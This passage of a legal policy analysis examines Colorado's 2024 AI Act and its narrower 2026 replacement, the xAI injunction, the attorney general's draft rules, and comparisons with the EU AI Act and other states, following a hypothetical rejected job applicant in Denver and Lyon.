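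The text of the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is broader, because it bars Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation, without limiting this to xAI. The bar also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including the 2026 Act. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The bar covers every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

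The 2026 Act could therefore take effect on January 1, 2027, with nobody able to enforce its new duties. If Weiser adopted the final rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to file, and the court could take months to decide. Unless the court changed the order, an employer that ignored the law in the meantime would face no penalty later.

### What the 2026 Act dropped and kept

Polis had convened another working group in October 2025, with members from industry, consumer groups, hospitals and schools. The group published a proposal in March 2026. After two years of stalemate, the legislature moved quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, the bill was under deliberation on May 1 and passed on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14.

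The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies also no longer have to publish a statement about their systems or, as Goodwin notes, report discrimination they discover to the attorney general. Vendors must still give their customers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and must tell them about important updates. Vendors and customers must keep records for at least three years.

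The new law is broader than the old one in some ways, since it applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which need not involve AI in the usual sense. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, give the example of a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. The technology must "materially influence" a decision, meaning its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law is narrower in other ways, since it drops legal services from the covered fields and exempts much of what health-care organisations do outside employment. It also exempts consumer chatbots that are not marketed for important decisions and whose terms forbid such use, so the consumer version of Grok would probably be exempt.

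A compromise on liability settled the dispute that had blocked the 2025 deal. If someone proves discrimination under Colorado's existing civil rights law, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. For example, if a court awards $100,000 and finds the deployer 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent, the developer owes $30,000, and the new law adds no duty to cover the deployer's share. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or agreed. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination.

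### The rejected applicant under the new law

The Denver applicant whose two-year career break the software recorded as five years would keep most of her individual rights, in altered form. The employer must tell her before the decision that it uses ADMT, but a prominent notice near the online application form is enough. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain how she can request more information. On request, she can learn the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

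The new statute drops the old requirement to state the principal reasons for the decision, which is a loss to her. An employer might truthfully write that "software scored your application and we interviewed the highest scorers", which would not tell her about the five-year error.

If she finds the error, she can have it corrected. But the Act does not require the employer to correct a score, so she also needs the right to human review. That right is stronger in one respect, because the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant original evidence and must not simply defer to the software. These requirements address much of Crootof, Kaminski and Price's criticism of laws that add a human without specifying the human's role.

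Under the replacement Act, an employer must give a rejected applicant human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 Act required it if technically feasible. A company with 10,000 applicants could argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much. The replacement Act still does not define what would make a rejection wrong, or expressly require the reviewer to be someone other than the recruiter who first rejected the applicant.

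Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. With that budget, the office is unlikely to investigate many individual complaints.

### The draft rules

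The Act left important details to Weiser, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. His department published a first draft on August 11, 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that the draft went well beyond the statute, specifying what employers must tell a rejected applicant and who is qualified to review the decision. The department issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

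The proposal most useful to the Denver applicant would treat a system's scores and inferences as personal data. She could then ask for her score of 41 and probably for the software's conclusion that she had been out of work for five years. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, which would protect the vendor but would not show the applicant that the software had misread a date.

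The revised draft would also presume that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw the software's output and reached a matching result. The Chamber replied that a careful recruiter may agree with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but only the employer knows how its recruiter decided, and the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence, such as records of an independent review.

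Business groups asked for at least another twelve months to comply. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber complained that the department had published no estimate of the rules' cost. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in its testimony that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the date the law would begin to apply.

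The lawsuit is on hold until the rules are final. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended. The 2026 Act removed the duty of care and the diversity exemption, on which xAI built most of its speech and equality claims, so the company may need to amend its complaint. Federal opposition has continued. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. In the statement, which would not bind courts, the commission suggested that federal consumer protection law may preempt even the new version of the Colorado law, because its liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' output.

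### Rights without system-wide duties

Colorado's original statute combined the two parts of what Kaminski considers a workable regime, individual rights and system-wide rules. The state removed most of the system-wide rules before they took effect. Goodwin describes the change as a pivot from accountability to transparency and individual rights.

The change also weakens the rights that remain. Kaminski and Malgieri had proposed drawing explanations from impact assessments, but under the 2026 Act an employer may have no assessment to draw on. A vendor's general description of its product will not show how the system treats applicants in Denver. The Act requires Weiser to consult consumer advocates about his rules but does not require companies to consult the people their software scores.

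Goodwin expects many companies to test their systems anyway. Each company is now liable for its own share of the fault in a discrimination case and cannot shift that liability by contract, so it has a reason to collect evidence that it took care. Colorado's privacy law may also still require some companies to assess how they use data. Goodwin's prediction is plausible for a large vendor with many customers and much to lose.

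It is less convincing for the employer in Denver. The applicant can use her new rights to correct the misread date, but the penalty for career breaks would remain, and nothing in her own file would suggest that it shuts out more women than men. She would have to suspect that pattern before she could sue over it. The 2024 Act required the employer to check for it every year, but the 2026 Act makes the check optional, and an employer worried about lawsuits might prefer not to have the results on file.

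## Colorado compared with the EU and other states

The EU published its AI Act eight weeks after Colorado's governor signed the 2024 Act. Both laws used the terms "high-risk," "deployer" and "risk management." Colorado has since dropped most of the duties it placed on companies, while the EU has kept its duties but postponed many of them.

Kaminski has written at length about the EU's AI Act. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, she and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, explain the Act to American lawyers and criticise its design. They mention Colorado law only in two footnotes. In one, they cite a 2025 Colorado bill, SB 25-143, as an example of a state banning or pausing some use of AI. In the other, they say that Colorado's 2024 Act technically passed before the EU's, but that "it is primarily an antidiscrimination law, not as omnibus".

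Kaminski has rarely commented directly on the 2024 Act, and the difference she points to here is real. Colorado's duty of care concerned discrimination, whereas the EU Act aims to protect health, safety and every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The EU Act sorts uses of AI into three tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, reading employees' emotions. It regulates high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most others to voluntary codes. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still drafting the Act, so they added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

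### A hiring tool treated like an elevator

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules come from EU product safety law, which also governs toys and elevators. A manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. National authorities then monitor the market and can order a recall.

Kaminski and Selbst think this model fits elevators better than software that makes decisions about people, which they compare to a bureaucratic process. An elevator either can carry its load or can't, but whether a hiring score treats people fairly also depends on the employer's cut-off and on what the recruiter does with the number.

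The product model puts most of the duties on the vendor. The vendor designs the software so that a person can oversee it, and writes instructions on how much oversight it needs. The employer must follow those instructions and assign trained staff with authority to act. Crootof, Kaminski and Price had already objected that this division of duties in the draft law left nobody really responsible for the person and the machine together.

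The EU Act does not require an ordinary private employer to do an impact assessment. It requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. The 2024 Act would therefore have required more of the Denver delivery company than the EU Act would require of a similar company in Lyon.

The model also treats some harm as acceptable, since vendors must reduce risks only to an "acceptable" level. Under EU fundamental rights law, the test is usually whether somebody violated a right, not how much measurable harm followed. Many of the officials who enforce the EU AI Act will have a background in product safety. Finland, for example, has given a leading role to its transport and communications agency.

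### Private standards and a late timetable

Kaminski and Selbst call the EU Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its binding duties and large fines surround much softer rules. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how representative that is. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to fill such gaps. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice.

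They object to private bodies settling questions about fundamental rights. They acknowledge some safeguards. The EU's top court has required public access to such standards, and the European Commission can reject inadequate ones and write its own. But they doubt that the Commission would defend rights as firmly as a court. They also warn that American and Chinese preferences could enter European law through international standards.

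European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now begin on December 2, 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices on August 2, 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the completion of the standards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

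Lawmakers postponed binding duties partly because private committees had not finished the standards, which supports Kaminski and Selbst's point about how much depends on them. The delay does not show that the finished standards will be weak. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, worries instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments changed little except the dates. Both criticisms could prove right, because careful companies can spend a lot complying with a vague law that careless ones satisfy easily.

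### What a rejected applicant could do in Lyon

If the same software rejected an applicant in Lyon after the EU rules took effect, the employer would have to tell her that it had used a high-risk system. She could ask for an explanation, a right lawmakers added after data protection regulators complained that the draft ignored the people AI affects. She could also complain to the market authority, but the EU Act gives her no right to sue the employer or the vendor, or to make anyone reconsider the decision. Kaminski and Selbst call the near-absence of individual rights "bizarre" in a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

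The GDPR would fill part of this gap by letting her complain to a data protection authority, sue the authority if its response was inadequate, or sue the employer directly. A national court could refer questions from her case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings have strengthened the GDPR's protections. However, if a recruiter had made the final choice, she might not be able to use the GDPR's right to contest solely automated decisions.

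Kaminski and Selbst accept that the EU can partly justify the product safety approach of its AI Act because other EU laws protect individuals. This is one reason the AI Act would be a poor model for other countries, since a country that copied it alone would get the product rules without the accompanying individual rights. The GDPR gives other countries a reason to adopt similar law because it restricts sending Europeans' data to places without adequate protection, but the AI Act has no such mechanism.

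### The EU Act and the two Colorado laws

| | EU AI Act | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed use, such as hiring, or a safety role in a regulated product | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Who checks | The vendor certifies hiring software itself; authorities can inspect later | Companies assess themselves; the attorney general can ask for the assessment | Companies keep records; no assessment duty |
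| Standards | Following official standards creates a presumption of compliance | Recognised frameworks guide the risk programme and support a defence | No comparable role |
| Individual rights | Notice, explanation and complaint; the GDPR adds others | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Notice, information on request, correction and limited human review |
| Enforcement | National authorities; fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of revenue for many breaches | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to correct until 2030 |

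All three laws have trouble with software that advises a person who then makes the decision. Under the EU Act, a vendor can declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it performs only a minor or preparatory task. No regulator reviews the declaration beforehand. Kaminski and Selbst warn that the exception encourages companies to add a human, perhaps only for show. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a vendor of software that scores job applicants probably could not use it.

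The 2026 Act has no such limit on its "materially influence" test. In Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026), the Denver lawyer Cody Barela predicts that some vendors will say their recruiting tools only organise information. The presumption of influence in the attorney general's draft rules would make that harder to argue.

Priebe and Riley (2026) write in *Colorado's AI Reset* that Colorado's 2024 law took its conceptual structure from the EU. They see its replacement as the strongest sign yet that the European model will not dominate in American states. They are right about the shared vocabulary, but the 2024 Act placed heavier assessment duties on employers than the EU Act does and included an appeal in the statute itself. Its repeal is therefore better evidence about the politics of required assessments than about how the EU's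 product rules would work in the United States.

### Four other states

California has regulated automated decisions piece by piece. Gross (2025) reports in *California v Colorado* that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan defended this approach by arguing that a broad law can lose its focus. But she had twice reintroduced a bill on automated decisions that closely resembled Colorado's. California's civil rights and privacy agencies each adopted rules in 2025, which Bloomberg Government describes as focused on disclosure.

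The civil rights rules also let an employer accused of discrimination cite its own bias audits in its defence, which some lawyers call a "backdoor mandate" for audits. The rules encourage audits without requiring them, though the incentive is weaker for an employer that suspects the results will be bad.

Connecticut twice failed to pass a broad law on developers and deployers, then adopted a narrower one, SB 5, in 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes it as covering chatbots, young people's safety and developers of the most advanced models. The law also creates a sandbox in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. For employment decisions, it requires notice and allows bias audits as a defence but does not require them.

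Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, directs a state commission to study whether independent organisations could check AI systems against best practice. Such independent checks would address a weakness Kaminski sees in self-assessment.

New York came closest to keeping the broad approach. S 1169, the New York AI Act, would require reasonable care against discrimination, notice, an appeal process and independent audits of high-risk systems. The Business Council objected in *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026) that the bill would cover everyday business software, impose costly audits on both vendors and their customers, and let individuals sue. Senators amended the bill in May 2026. BillTrack50's summary, *NY S01169*, mentions only the attorney general as enforcer.

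The New York Senate passed S 1169 by 48 votes to 13 on June 3, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly, where the 2025 version had died. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* lists no action since then. The legislature adjourned the week of the vote, and the bill will lapse with the 2025–2026 session unless the Assembly acts. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes narrower bills that passed both chambers, including one requiring larger employers to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and jobs.

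### From assessments to disclosure

Colorado, Connecticut and California are clearly moving toward disclosure of AI use in decisions about jobs. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, told Bloomberg Government that AI is now so common that a notice will protect few people. He also thought that more disclosure might eventually provide enough information to hold some companies accountable. That would require someone to gather and compare the disclosures, which a single rejected applicant cannot do.

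The trend does not extend to all uses of AI. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires outside audits of developers of the most advanced models from 2028. Colorado's HB 1139 barred health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated group data and required a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that AI recommends. Unlike a notice requirement, these rules limit what an insurer may do. In November 2026, New Jersey was considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

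Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia all pulled back from broad assessment duties before any state had results from a working law to show whether requiring broad assessments helped find discrimination or merely produced paperwork.

### Fifty laws or one

Engine, which lobbies for startups, wants a single national framework. It counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026 and argues that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of duties. This is a burden for a small company, which has fewer customers to spread its legal costs across.

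The number of bills overstates the problem, though, because most never become law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) found that enacted laws were still limited in number and reach. States also copy one another. Engine itself reports that California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called the process a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

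Supporters of state action point out that Congress has not passed a general AI law. Bauer-Kahan would prefer a federal law but told Gross that this Congress would not do what people in her state want. State laws can also serve as experiments. If Colorado requires review of rejections and Connecticut requires only notice, researchers could compare how often employers correct mistakes in each state, provided the laws take effect and someone collects the results.

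Kaminski has used state laws mainly as examples of good or bad design, such as Washington's bill on government decisions and Colorado's privacy rules. In those works, she does not argue that states rather than Congress should regulate AI. But Kaminski and Selbst's history of European data protection is relevant to that question. Some European countries passed their own laws in the 1970s, an EU directive followed in the 1990s, and the GDPR came in 2016. Kaminski and Selbst think this gradual development gave the GDPR public support and experienced institutions, and that the AI Act, drafted in three years, lacks both. They also note that the EU adopted the GDPR because national versions of the directive had become too different.

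That history suggests that the United States should let states legislate first and have Congress set a common rule once it can build on their experience. Europe took about forty years to reach a common rule. In the meantime, an American wrongly rejected by hiring software would depend on whatever rights her state gave her.
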